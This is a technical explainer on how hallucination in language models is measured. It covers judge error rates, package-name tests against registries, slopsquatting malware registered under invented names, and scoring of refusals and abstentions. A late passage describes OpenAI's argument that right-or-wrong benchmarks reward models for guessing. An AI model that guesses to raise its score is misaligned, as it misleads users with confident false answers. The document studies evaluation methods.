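Suppose a model hallucinates in 3% of its summaries. The judge catches 70% of the hallucinations and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, which means that it wrongly flags 5% of the faithful summaries. The rate that the tester measures is:

measured rate = true rate × share caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Of 10,000 summaries, 300 contain a hallucination. The judge flags 210 of these, along with 485 of the 9,700 faithful summaries. The measured hallucination rate is 695 ÷ 10,000, or about 7%, more than twice the true rate of 3%. About 70% of the flagged summaries are faithful.

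The same judge distorts other rates differently:

| True rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 5.0% |
| 1% | 70 | 495 | 5.7% |
| 3% | 210 | 485 | 7.0% |
| 10% | 700 | 450 | 11.5% |
| 30% | 2,100 | 350 | 24.5% |

The measured hallucination rate is too high for models that rarely hallucinate. For models that hallucinate often, missed hallucinations outnumber false alarms, so the measured rate is too low. A model that hallucinates three times as often as another may therefore appear only slightly worse, with a measured rate of 7.0% against 5.7%.

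A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards to the model's true rate, but small mistakes in those error rates matter. If the false-alarm rate were really 6% and the tester assumed 5%, the estimate for the model in the example would be 4.5% instead of 3%.

A low measured hallucination rate limits how many false alarms the detector can have raised. HHEM flagged 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so if most of those summaries were faithful, it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 3.3% of the faithful ones. This doesn't show how many hallucinations HHEM missed, and HHEM may raise more false alarms on other models' summaries.

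The share of flags that are false also depends on the subject. In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), hallucination rates differed by a factor of 37 between three sets of questions, so most of a judge's flags could be right on one set and wrong on another. In the same experiment, a judging model gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. The evidence is weak, because the study covered only 600 answers from four very small models, but it suggests that a tester should check a judge on the kind of output it will be judging.

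### Compared with a registry lookup

A registry lookup needs no judgement of meaning. Apart from errors such as extracting the wrong name from a response, it produces almost no false alarms, so a true rate of 3% is measured as about 3%. With enough names, it would clearly distinguish a model with a rate of 1% from one with a rate of 3%.

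## Running a package-name test step by step

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) describes a package-name test with four steps: collecting prompts, having language models write code, extracting the package names and looking them up in a registry. Spracklen and colleagues presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and several later researchers have reused their prompts or their method. Most errors in such a test come from collecting the wrong names or comparing them with a list from the wrong date. The lookup itself is rarely wrong.

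Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, repeated the test on five newer models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. He later found that about a fifth of the hallucinations he had counted were errors in his test. In November 2026 he published a fourth version, which replaces all the earlier figures.

### Choosing the prompts

Spracklen and colleagues made two sets of prompts for Python and two for JavaScript. They wanted the prompts to resemble programmers' everyday requests, and they wanted more than existing sets contained. HumanEval, for example, is a widely used set of 164 coding problems.

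One set of prompts comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It covers 240 subject tags with more than 5,000 questions each. For each tag, it includes the 20 questions from 2023 with the most votes and the 20 older questions with the most votes, which gives 9,600 prompts per language.

For the other set of prompts, the researchers took the official descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded packages in each registry, PyPI and npm, and had the language model Llama-2 70B turn each description into a one-sentence request for code. This set again covers two periods and has about as many prompts as the first. One prompt asks for Python code that uses Selenium, a real package, to automate a web application.

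The Stack Overflow questions are realistic, but some need no package or even no code. The instructions therefore told the models to reply "None" if a question needed no code. Many of the most popular questions, along with good answers, are probably also in models' training data.

Each request based on a package description has at least one real package that does the job, so a model can't fail because no suitable package exists. But some requests don't leave the choice of package to the model. The Selenium prompt names the package. Another prompt asks for a web server built with `http.server`, a module that comes with Python, so the right code needs no package.

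Churilov reused both sets unchanged to keep his results comparable with the earlier ones. But the prompts have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their hallucination rates.

### Natural and induced prompts

Both sets are meant to be natural, since nobody planted false names in them. The distinction between natural and induced hallucination comes from *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper treats both prompts that name a nonexistent package and requests to support a fictional programming interface as attempts to induce a hallucination.

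Krishna and colleagues combined seven openings, such as "Can you help me write", with 13 tasks. They gave each model all 91 combinations five times in each of three programming languages. The rate for each model in each language is therefore based on 455 responses, and the lowest possible rate above zero is 0.22%. Induced hallucinations were nearly twice as common as natural ones. This ratio is uncertain because, as Krishna and colleagues point out, they made far fewer attempts to induce hallucinations.

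Others have found larger differences. When Djire and colleagues planted false package names in their prompts, hallucination rates rose by up to 45 percentage points (*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*). Raj and Sahu (*Names Can Hurt*, 2026) wrote 300 Python prompts, ranging from routine jobs to deliberate traps. They ran the prompts on Llama 3.1 8B with a tool that flags suspicious package names and gives the model a second try. After the second try, the tool flagged no names in the two easiest groups, but it still flagged a name for 73% of the prompts in the hardest group.

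With differences this large, an overall rate that mixes the two kinds of prompt means very little. Suppose a model hallucinates on 5% of natural prompts and 60% of induced ones. If the tester replaced ten of 100 natural prompts with induced ones, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 10.5%, although the model had not changed.

Natural prompts better reflect ordinary use. Induced prompts test what happens when a user misremembers a package name or copies a false one from another chatbot.

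### Generating the responses

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on Python, three from OpenAI and 13 open ones that anyone can download. They tested only 14 on JavaScript, because two of the open models specialise in Python. That made 30 runs of 19,200 prompts each, or 576,000 code samples.

The instructions called for only code, with explanatory text only when absolutely necessary. This probably reduced the number of install commands, since these are usually notes to the user rather than part of the program.

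The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to 0.7. In separate runs on four models, hallucination rates rose with temperature, most sharply at the highest settings. If a tester compares two models at different temperatures, the difference in their rates may therefore come from the settings. The researchers also ran the open models in a compressed form that fits on ordinary hardware, as many users do.

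Each model answered each prompt once. One answer per prompt is enough to estimate an average rate over many prompts, but not to show whether a model would invent the same name again. Spracklen and colleagues repeated some prompts ten times to find out.

Churilov ran 39,969 prompts on each of the five models in late April 2026, mostly at default settings. Five responses were missing, which left 199,840. He estimates the cost at about $1,160, including a partial run that he discarded.

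He also couldn't fix the model version he was testing, because DeepSeek's public service doesn't allow it. He meant to test DeepSeek V3.2, but some responses from the same period carried the identifier of a newer model, so the company may have switched models during the run. Storing the version and the time with every response makes such a change visible. The time is also needed for a fair lookup later.

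### Extracting the package names

Package names can't be read reliably from the import lines of code, because those lines name modules, and a module's name can differ from its package's. For example, the module PIL comes from the package Pillow. Spracklen and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can determine for certain from code alone which packages it needs.

They collected names in three other ways:

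- They searched the responses for `pip install` and `npm install` commands. These are unambiguous, and they are also the commands that would download an attacker's package. But they appeared in only 7% of the output.
- They gave each piece of code back to the model that had written it and asked which packages it needed. A programmer might do the same after an error message about a missing package.
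- They gave the model the original request again and asked which packages would be useful for it.

The two follow-up questions supplied nearly all the names. For example, of GPT-4 Turbo's 76,313 references to Python packages, only 1,381 came from install commands. The results therefore mostly show which packages models name when asked for a list, and these may differ from the packages they use in code.

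The hallucination rate in install commands can differ greatly from the rate across all package references. For CodeLlama 7B, 16% of the Python packages in install commands were hallucinations, compared with 26% of all its references. For the smallest DeepSeek model, the rate was higher in install commands, at 27% compared with 14% overall.

The wording of the follow-up questions may also have encouraged invention. Both told the model to begin its response with the name of a package, though the first allowed "None" if there was no code. If a script needs only Python's standard library, the model can't answer correctly in this format, because it has to name either a package the script doesn't need or a module that isn't in PyPI. Answers were also limited to 64 tokens, so a longer list could break off in the middle of a name, and the fragment would look like an invented package unless the tester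 discarded it.

Other researchers extract names from the response itself. Krishna and colleagues use import lines, and Churilov uses import lines and install commands. This avoids leading questions but brings back the confusion between modules and packages.

The extraction program can also pick up words that aren't package names. An early version of Raj and Sahu's tool searched the whole response, including the English explanations, and reported words such as "python" and "github" as packages. It also extracted abbreviations, such as `np` from the common line `import numpy as np`. When a user typed "Install requests, flask and pandas.", the tool flagged "and" as a hallucination.

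The table shows how often three successive versions of the tool still flagged something after the model's second try. The prompts overlapped but were not identical.

| Version | Prompts with a flagged name |
|---|---|
| Reads the whole response | 55 of 70 (79%) |
| Reads only code, and ignores abbreviations | 33 of 58 (57%) |
| Also matches 24 common module names to their packages | 18 of 60 (30%) |

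More than half of the apparent hallucinations in the first version were therefore probably errors by the tool. (Raj and Sahu also updated another part of the tool before the last run, so the table of module names may not account for the whole of the final drop.)

Extraction errors can also make a model look better. In *Slopsquatting* (2026), the software developer Tim Schipper describes searching a month of his coding agents' transcripts for install commands. The first version of his script picked up the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries", which all passed the lookup because each is the name of a registered package. In a test, such words would count as valid references and lower the mention-level rate.

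A test can miss invented names if its program never extracts them for lookup. Churilov's program takes only the first package after `pip install`, so it would extract `requests` from `pip install requests flask` and miss `flask`. It also ignores requirements files and the install commands of less common tools.

### Comparing names with a dated list

Spracklen and colleagues used master lists of the packages in PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024. They describe their rates as lower bounds because attackers may have registered some invented names before that date, and those names would pass. That error does lower the rates, but others raise them, including questions that demand a package when none is needed, so the true rates could also be lower than the published ones.

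An old list can also cause false alarms. garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for security weaknesses, compares package names with stored lists. Its documentation warns that if the list is older than the model's training data, the tool may flag real packages that appeared in between. A newer list may cause the tool to pass an invented name that somebody has since registered. By default, garak's Python and JavaScript checks use lists from 31 October 2024, so a model that recommends a package released in 2025 would fail them unless the tester supplied a newer list.

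Krishna and colleagues, who ran their experiments with garak, recorded when each package first appeared in its registry, then compared each model's output with the packages that existed at the end of its training data. The model can't have learned about newer packages, so they count a newer name as a hallucination even if the package existed when the model named it. This catches invented names that attackers registered after training ended. But it would be unfair to a model with web search, which could find a package from last week and recommend it correctly.

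Deleted packages could also cause false alarms, because a model may name a package that its owner has since removed, but the effect is small in practice. Spracklen and colleagues found 12,871 packages that were in PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but gone by January 2024. Only 133 of them appeared among the hallucinated Python names, making up 0.17% of those names.

### Two live checks in two rounds

The first three versions of Churilov's study used package lists that came with Spracklen and colleagues' data. These lists were older than the model responses from April 2026, so some of the packages he counted as hallucinations already existed. For the fourth version, he checked the registries directly.

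He checked each name in two ways. For PyPI, he used the JSON API and the Simple API. For npm, he used the registry's own record and deps.dev, a separate service with information about packages. A response code of 200 meant that the package existed, and 404 meant that it did not. He recorded anything else, such as a server error, as unknown.

A name counted as absent only if both methods returned 404 in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, on 7 and 8 November 2026. If the two methods disagreed, the name counted as unknown. The second method protects against a fault in one interface, and the second round protects against a temporary problem. None of the 14,821 requests ended in a server error or a rate-limit refusal.

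Churilov wrote down his definitions before the first live check and logged 20 later changes, 13 of them made before the check began. A written record makes it harder to adjust the rules until the result looks right. But he kept the plan and the log on his own computer, so nobody else can confirm the dates.

The earlier versions had 3,445 different names as possible hallucinations. Before the live checks, Churilov removed those that couldn't be package hallucinations:

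- 696 were extraction noise, such as pieces of file paths and placeholders from templates.
- 231 broke the registries' naming rules, for example because they contained a space. No package can have such a name.
- 54 were the module names of real Python packages. For example, `import cv2` is the correct way to load the package opencv-python.

He applied the last rule only to names that never appeared in an install command. `import cv2` is correct code, but when a model recommends installing a package under a module name, the command fetches whatever is registered under that exact name, so the name has to go through the lookup.

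That left 2,464 names. The models had named these packages in April, but a lookup in November shows only whether a package exists at that point. Churilov therefore compared when each existing package first appeared with the time of the response.

| Result of the live checks | Verdict | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Hallucination | 2,257 |
| Exists, but first appeared after the response | Hallucination that somebody registered later | 25 |
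| Exists, and first appeared before the response | Not a hallucination | 161 |
| No clear answer, for example because a registry had removed the package | Unknown | 21 |

If he had relied on the November registries without checking dates, he would have wrongly passed 25 names, one of which had contained malware. The old lists had caused a larger error in the other direction, with 161 real packages counted as hallucinations.

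### Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the earlier versions counted 1,394 hallucinated mentions, including repeated mentions of the same name. The corrections removed 296 of them:

| Reason for removal | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Module name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| Name that no registry would accept | 44 |
| Unknown | 11 |
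| Spelling variant of an existing package | 1 |
| **Total removed** | **296** |
| **Remaining** | **1,098** |

Nearly two thirds of the removed mentions were module names in correct import lines. Extraction noise doesn't appear in the breakdown, presumably because the earlier versions had already excluded it from their counts.

The corrections lowered Haiku's rate from 4.62% to 3.63% of package mentions, and the other four models' rates fell by similar proportions. Some of the corrections depend on judgement. An attacker can't use a name with a space in it, but a model that recommends one may still have invented a package. Counting the 44 mentions of such names as hallucinations would raise the total to 1,142. The unknown names matter less, since the total would rise only to 1,109 even if all 11 mentions were hallucinations.

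### From 127 shared names to 104

Churilov also counted the names that all five models had invented. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of every model in the test. The earlier versions reported 127 such names, 109 in PyPI and 18 in npm, but the corrected number is 104. Schipper's September 2026 article and others from before the correction give 127.

The correction was larger than the difference between these totals. When Churilov went back to his stored data, he found 121 Python names instead of 109, so the original list should have had 139 names. He removed 33 of the 121 Python names:

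- 26 appeared only in correct import lines.
- 3 belonged to packages that already existed.
- 3 were unknown.
- 1 was an extraction error.

That left 88. Two of the 18 npm names also belonged to existing packages, which left 16.

The 104 may still include some correct code. Four of the npm names, among them `@ember/service`, belong to Ember, a framework for building web applications. Ember supplies these modules inside its main package, so `@ember/service` has no entry of its own in npm. A program that imports it is correct, as Schipper points out, but a command to install it would fail. Churilov's rule for module names covers only Python, so he kept all four. (No outsider can register them, because only Ember's owners can publish under `@ember`.)

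For Python, he took the module names from a published table of about 1,157 modules. The table omits rarer modules, so he still counts some correct import lines as hallucinations, mostly for names that only a few models produced.

Private packages also cause false alarms. Schipper looked up 34 package names that his coding agents had tried to install. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a tool he had written himself and never published.

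### Standard-library modules

Python's standard library isn't in PyPI, so the lookup will count `os`, `math` and `json` as hallucinations unless the tester adds the library's modules to the list of valid names.

Djire and colleagues asked eight small open models to recommend packages for 1,000 Python tasks and compared the answers with the names in PyPI on 4 March 2026. With default decoding (the models' standard way of choosing each word), the hallucination rate was 24.7% if standard-library modules counted as valid and 32.3% if they didn't. Nearly a quarter of the apparent hallucinations in the second count were therefore modules that come with Python.

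The correction changed the hallucination rate by 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to reduce hallucinations, and it reversed the order of two methods. With the correction, having the model review and revise its own answer gave a slightly lower rate (19.0%) than always picking the most likely next word (19.3%). Without the correction, reviewing gave a slightly higher rate (28.4% against 27.4%).

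Another option is to leave standard-library modules out of the count instead of treating them as valid packages. That would raise the corrected rate from 24.7% to about 27%, because the total number of names would be smaller.

Churilov also excluded standard-library modules, but the rule removed nothing because none of the possible hallucinations in his earlier versions was a standard-library module. Python programs often import modules such as `os` and `json`, so the names he extracted from import lines must have included many of them. An earlier stage of his test presumably filtered them out, though he doesn't specify which stage.

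His result therefore doesn't contradict that of Djire and colleagues. They measured how large the error is when a tester doesn't correct for it, while his count was already free of it. Their models were also more likely to answer with standard-library modules, because they were told to list packages and nothing else. Spracklen and colleagues asked for lists in much the same way and describe no correction for the standard library, so some of their Python rates may be too high.

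### Real names for the wrong package

A lookup can also pass a bad recommendation. Suppose a programmer wants to extract tables from PDF files, which the Python package tabula-py can do, but a model recommends `pip install tabula`. The command works because PyPI has a package called tabula. When Schipper looked it up on 2 September 2026, he found a formatter for plain-text tables that has nothing to do with PDF files and was last released in November 2012.

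The package existed when the model named it, so this isn't a package hallucination, and the test records a valid reference. But the programmer still gets the wrong software. Schipper found a similar case with haystack, a tool for searching a computer's memory. Programmers who want the Haystack framework for building applications with language models need haystack-ai instead.

Raj and Sahu argue that such cases are very common. Their tool flagged package names 179 times, and in 90 of these cases the name was already in PyPI. The tool flagged those 90 because a trained classifier marked their records as suspicious, based mainly on how many maintainers the package had and whether it linked to a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Raj and Sahu conclude that a lookup alone would have missed half of the hallucinations.

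That figure is probably too high. Of the 90 flags, 36 were for `pil`, the name of an old package that is still in PyPI. The tool extracts names from import lines as well as install commands, and `import PIL` is the correct way to load Pillow. The tool has a table that matches PIL to Pillow, but uses it only if PyPI has no package under the extracted name. A correct import of Pillow would therefore go straight to the classifier, which labeled `pil` suspicious. The same goes for `tabula`, since programmers load tabula-py with `import tabula`. Raj and Sahu don't report how many of the flags came from install commands, where these names would fetch the wrong package.

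A malicious package can pass in the same way if an attacker registers a name the model invented before the check, as Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui point out in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The lookup also doesn't examine a package's dependencies, any of which could be malicious.

The five models in Churilov's study named at least 23 packages that had once contained malware. The registries had removed the malware, but in 13 cases npm had kept the name and put a harmless placeholder under it. A simple lookup would pass all 13, even though attackers had already used those names. Churilov found them by also searching OSV, a public database of security problems that includes malicious packages.

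A database of known malware doesn't help with packages that nobody has reported. Hillah and colleagues therefore also examined each package's record in PyPI, including its age, its number of releases and whether it named an author. They tested this on 1,734 pieces of Python code that six models wrote, some in response to requests for obscure or invented libraries. The extra check flagged ten pieces that an ordinary lookup had passed.

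All ten flags came from two packages, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate discoveries. OSV did not list either package as malicious, and Hillah and colleagues don't claim that either is. A beginner's new package can have the same sparse record as an attacker's, so their method gave each flag a probability of only about 30% and left the decision to a human reviewer.

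## Scoring errors, abstentions and refusals

The same outputs can put a model at the top or bottom of a ranking, depending on what the tester counts and what total the tester divides that count by.

### GPT-5.4-mini under three denominators

In the corrected results of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4-mini has either the highest or the lowest hallucination rate of the five models, depending on how the rate is calculated. It received 39,969 prompts and refused 31.51% of them, which left about 27,375 responses with usable code. These responses contained about 19,560 package mentions, of which 982 were hallucinated, spread across about 860 responses.

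- Per package mention, the rate is 982 ÷ 19,560, or 5.02%, the highest of the five.
- Per response, it is 860 ÷ 39,969, or 2.15%, the lowest of the five.
- Per non-refused response, it is 860 ÷ 27,375, or 3.14%, which is in the middle.

Churilov published the first two rates for every model. The last column is calculated from his figures by dividing the rate per response by the share of responses that weren't refusals. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the lowest rate.

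| Model | Refusals | Per mention | Per response | Per non-refused response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% (1) | 2.34% (2) | 2.37% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% (2) | 2.75% (4) | 3.39% (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% (3) | 3.39% (5) | 3.69% (5) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% (4) | 2.66% (3) | 2.71% (2) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% (5) | 2.15% (1) | 3.14% (3) |

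The order of the models is different in every column. Which differences are statistically significant also depends on the denominator. Per mention, the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini is the largest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini don't differ significantly. Per response, these two results are reversed.

GPT-5.4-mini does well per response because its refusals contain no packages but still count as responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drops from second place per mention to fourth per non-refused response because it names more packages, not because of refusals. It names about 1.06 per non-refused response, against 0.67 for DeepSeek V3.2, so each response has more chances to include an invented one.

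The right denominator depends on the question. The rate per mention estimates the chance that a package name in the output is invented, which is useful to someone who reviews dependencies one at a time. The rate per response estimates how often a request leads to an invented package. When comparing models with very different refusal rates, it is usually better to leave refusals out of the denominator, since a programmer who gets no code will probably ask again or try another model.

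Churilov defines "refusal" broadly, counting any response in which the model declined or returned no usable code, including an empty response or the word "none". Some of the Stack Overflow questions need no code, so "none" may sometimes be the right answer. But Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never refused the same questions, so either it wrote code where none was needed, or GPT-5.4-mini, which ran at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, failed to provide code that users wanted.

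The rate per non-refused response isn't completely fair either, because the prompts that a model answers may not be typical. The 3.14% figure is too low if GPT-5.4-mini refused mainly when it would otherwise have invented a package, and too high if it refused mainly when no package was needed, since the remaining prompts then gave it more chances to invent one than the other models had. A tester could avoid this problem by comparing the models only on prompts that all five answered.

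### Averages over packages and over prompts

Even without refusals, a tester has to decide whether a response that lists ten packages should count for more than a response that lists one. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports both a micro average, which weights every package equally, and a macro average, which weights every prompt equally:

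micro average = all hallucinated packages ÷ all packages

macro average = sum of the hallucination rates for each prompt ÷ number of prompts

Suppose a model answers one prompt with ten packages, six of them invented. It answers a second with two real packages and a third with an empty list. The micro average is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. Djire and colleagues count an empty list as a rate of 0%, so the macro average is (60% + 0% + 0%) ÷ 3, or 20%. Leaving the empty list out would raise it to 30%.

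The micro average is the same as the rate per mention. It shows how much invented material a model produces overall, but a few very long lists can dominate it. The macro average is closer to what a user should expect from a typical prompt.

The micro and macro averages can differ widely. When the small model Qwen-1.5b recommended packages for the programming language Rust, its micro average was 63.1% and its macro average was 39.8%. Across four languages, DeepSeek-1.3b ranked seventh of eight models by micro average (39.2%) but fourth by macro average (21.9%).

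Djire and colleagues conclude that prompts with long answers are also more prone to hallucination. Empty lists may also be part of the explanation. DeepSeek-1.3b averaged fewer than one package per Ruby prompt, so some of its lists must have been empty, and each empty list lowered its macro average. A model can therefore improve its macro average by returning nothing, just as GPT-5.4-mini's refusals improved its rate per response.

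The hallucination rate can also rise while the number of invented packages falls. One of the defences in the study, contrastive decoding, favours words that a model rates much more highly than a weaker model does. In Python, it raised the hallucination rate slightly, from 24.7% to 26.7%. But the models named far fewer packages, both real and invented. The total fell from 79,965 to 24,489, and the number of invented ones fell by about two thirds, from roughly 19,800 to 6,500.

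Djire and colleagues added a score called package utility to check whether a model still recommends useful packages with a defence in place. Each prompt came from a real package's description, so they used that package and those with the most similar descriptions as a reference set. The score is an F1 score that combines the share of recommended packages that were in the set with the share of the set that the model recommended, and an empty list scores 0.

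This score depends heavily on the size of the reference set. The average was 15.5 out of 100 when the set contained only the original package and 4.3 when it contained ten packages, mostly because models rarely recommended more than a few of the ten. A good package with an unusual description would also count as useless. The score is therefore better for comparing defences than for judging how useful each one is.

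### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

Question-answering tests have the same problem with denominators. AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, reports three main scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

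The third score was originally called the AA-Omniscience Index and is now the Net Score. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) described it as one point for a correct answer, minus one for an incorrect answer and zero for an abstention. Partially correct answers appear to earn nothing either way, which gives:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 set a record for accuracy on the original version of the test, at 67.2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave it a hallucination rate of 72.6%. These figures add up to more than 100% because accuracy is a share of all questions, while the hallucination rate is a share of those the model didn't answer correctly. By arithmetic, out of every 1,000 questions the model answered about 672 correctly, 238 incorrectly and 24 partially correctly, and didn't attempt 66.

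The 238 wrong answers are 24% of all questions, 25% of the questions the model attempted, and 73% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The last figure is the hallucination rate, though many people would take it to mean that nearly three quarters of the model's answers are false. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It also reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which would be impossible under that definition. Gemini answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly.

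The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A model can therefore answer many questions correctly and still have a high rate. A weaker model that answered 200 of 1,000 questions correctly, answered 300 incorrectly and declined 500 would give more wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.1, but its hallucination rate would be 37.5%, about half as high.

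This denominator also has an odd side effect. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 50 of the 66 questions that it didn't attempt. It would still give 238 wrong answers, but they would now be divided by 278 instead of 328, so its hallucination rate would rise from 73% to 86%. The overall ranking from Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%. With those weights, the model would gain 0.5 points for accuracy and lose 0.65 for hallucination, so learning 50 facts would lower its overall score slightly. (Learning the answers to questions it had got wrong would improve both scores.)

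On version 1.1 of the test, in early November 2026, each score had a different leader:

| Score | Leading model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it answered about 59% correctly and fewer than 5% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, since its net score wasn't among the top three.

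The hallucination rate is the least informative of the three by itself. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which is also the net score of a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

### Refusals on safety grounds

Models also decline questions for reasons unrelated to what they know. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 redirect some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, so the score combined the results of both models.

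Vals AI, another company that tests models, published two sets of scores instead. One included the answers from Claude Opus 4.8, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. The choice matters a lot in biology and cybersecurity, where Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all questions.

Scores that include the older model's answers are closer to what a customer gets. Counting refusals as failures shows what Claude Fable 5 does by itself but understates its knowledge. A hallucination test would normally record a safety refusal as an abstention, which would lower the hallucination rate even though the model hasn't recognised a gap in its knowledge. Testers should therefore count safety refusals separately from answers such as "I don't know", at least when the questions cover medicine, biology or computer security.

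### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes hallucination partly to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever p is above 0.

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, the first model abstains, while the second guesses and gets 40 right. A company choosing by accuracy would pick the second model, which scores 64% against 60%, even though it gave 360 false answers and the first gave none.

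The paper examines ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Nine of the ten grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions may lead the model to score a fair response with some hallucinations above an admission of ignorance.

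OpenAI therefore considers publishing more hallucination tests insufficient. Training a model to abstain may improve its score on one of these tests, but it will lower its scores on the many benchmarks that reward guessing. The paper instead proposes changing the scoring of those mainstream benchmarks. Giving a model access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing can still raise its score whenever the search finds nothing.

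### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed change is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how confident it should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" earns 0, the average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × k

This is above 0 only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets k ÷ (1 + k) equal to t and solves for k:

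k = t ÷ (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% confident should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% confidence it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, apparently by mistake. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67%.)

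The net score in AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Jackson and colleagues cite OpenAI's argument as a reason for penalising wrong answers more than abstentions. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 1.8% more of the questions correctly than Claude Fable 5, but its net score was the same. With a penalty of 1, this means it also answered 1.8% more of them incorrectly, as if it had guessed on a few more questions and been right half the time.

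Changing the penalty can reverse a ranking. The table shows scores under four penalties, calculated from the approximate shares of right and wrong answers on version 1.1. Only the scores for t = 0.5 are published net scores.

| Confidence t | Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −130 | 18 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead only if the threshold t is below about 0.35. But the comparison at 0.75 and 0.9 is unfair to both models, because their instructions didn't mention such a penalty. OpenAI wants the instructions to state t for this reason. One model can then be best at every threshold by answering more or fewer questions as t changes. Otherwise, the ranking depends on a penalty that the models weren't told about.

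OpenAI uses the term "behavioural calibration" for a model's ability to adjust when it answers and when it abstains to match a stated confidence threshold, t. It leaves open whether existing models have this ability. A tester could check by asking the same questions with t set to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A model that follows the instructions should abstain more often as t rises, and its remaining answers should be right more often.

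The proposal's main weakness is that its support is theoretical. The paper proves that guessing maximises scores under right-or-wrong grading and shows that such grading is common. It doesn't show that developers would produce models that hallucinate less if the benchmarks changed. That would depend on how much benchmark scores influence training, compared with other pressures such as users' preference for confident answers.

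The choice of t is also somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would match the harm from a wrong answer, but OpenAI accepts that this is impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user. A high penalty suits questions about drug doses better than software repairs that a programmer can easily test and discard if they fail.

Three categories are also too few for many answers. A model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, and a biography may contain one trivial error or ten serious ones. Some benchmarks handle severity differently. Artificial Analysis runs a version of Harvey LAB, a set of legal tasks, in which work with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. This protects clients from serious errors, but a document with one such error scores the same as a blank page.

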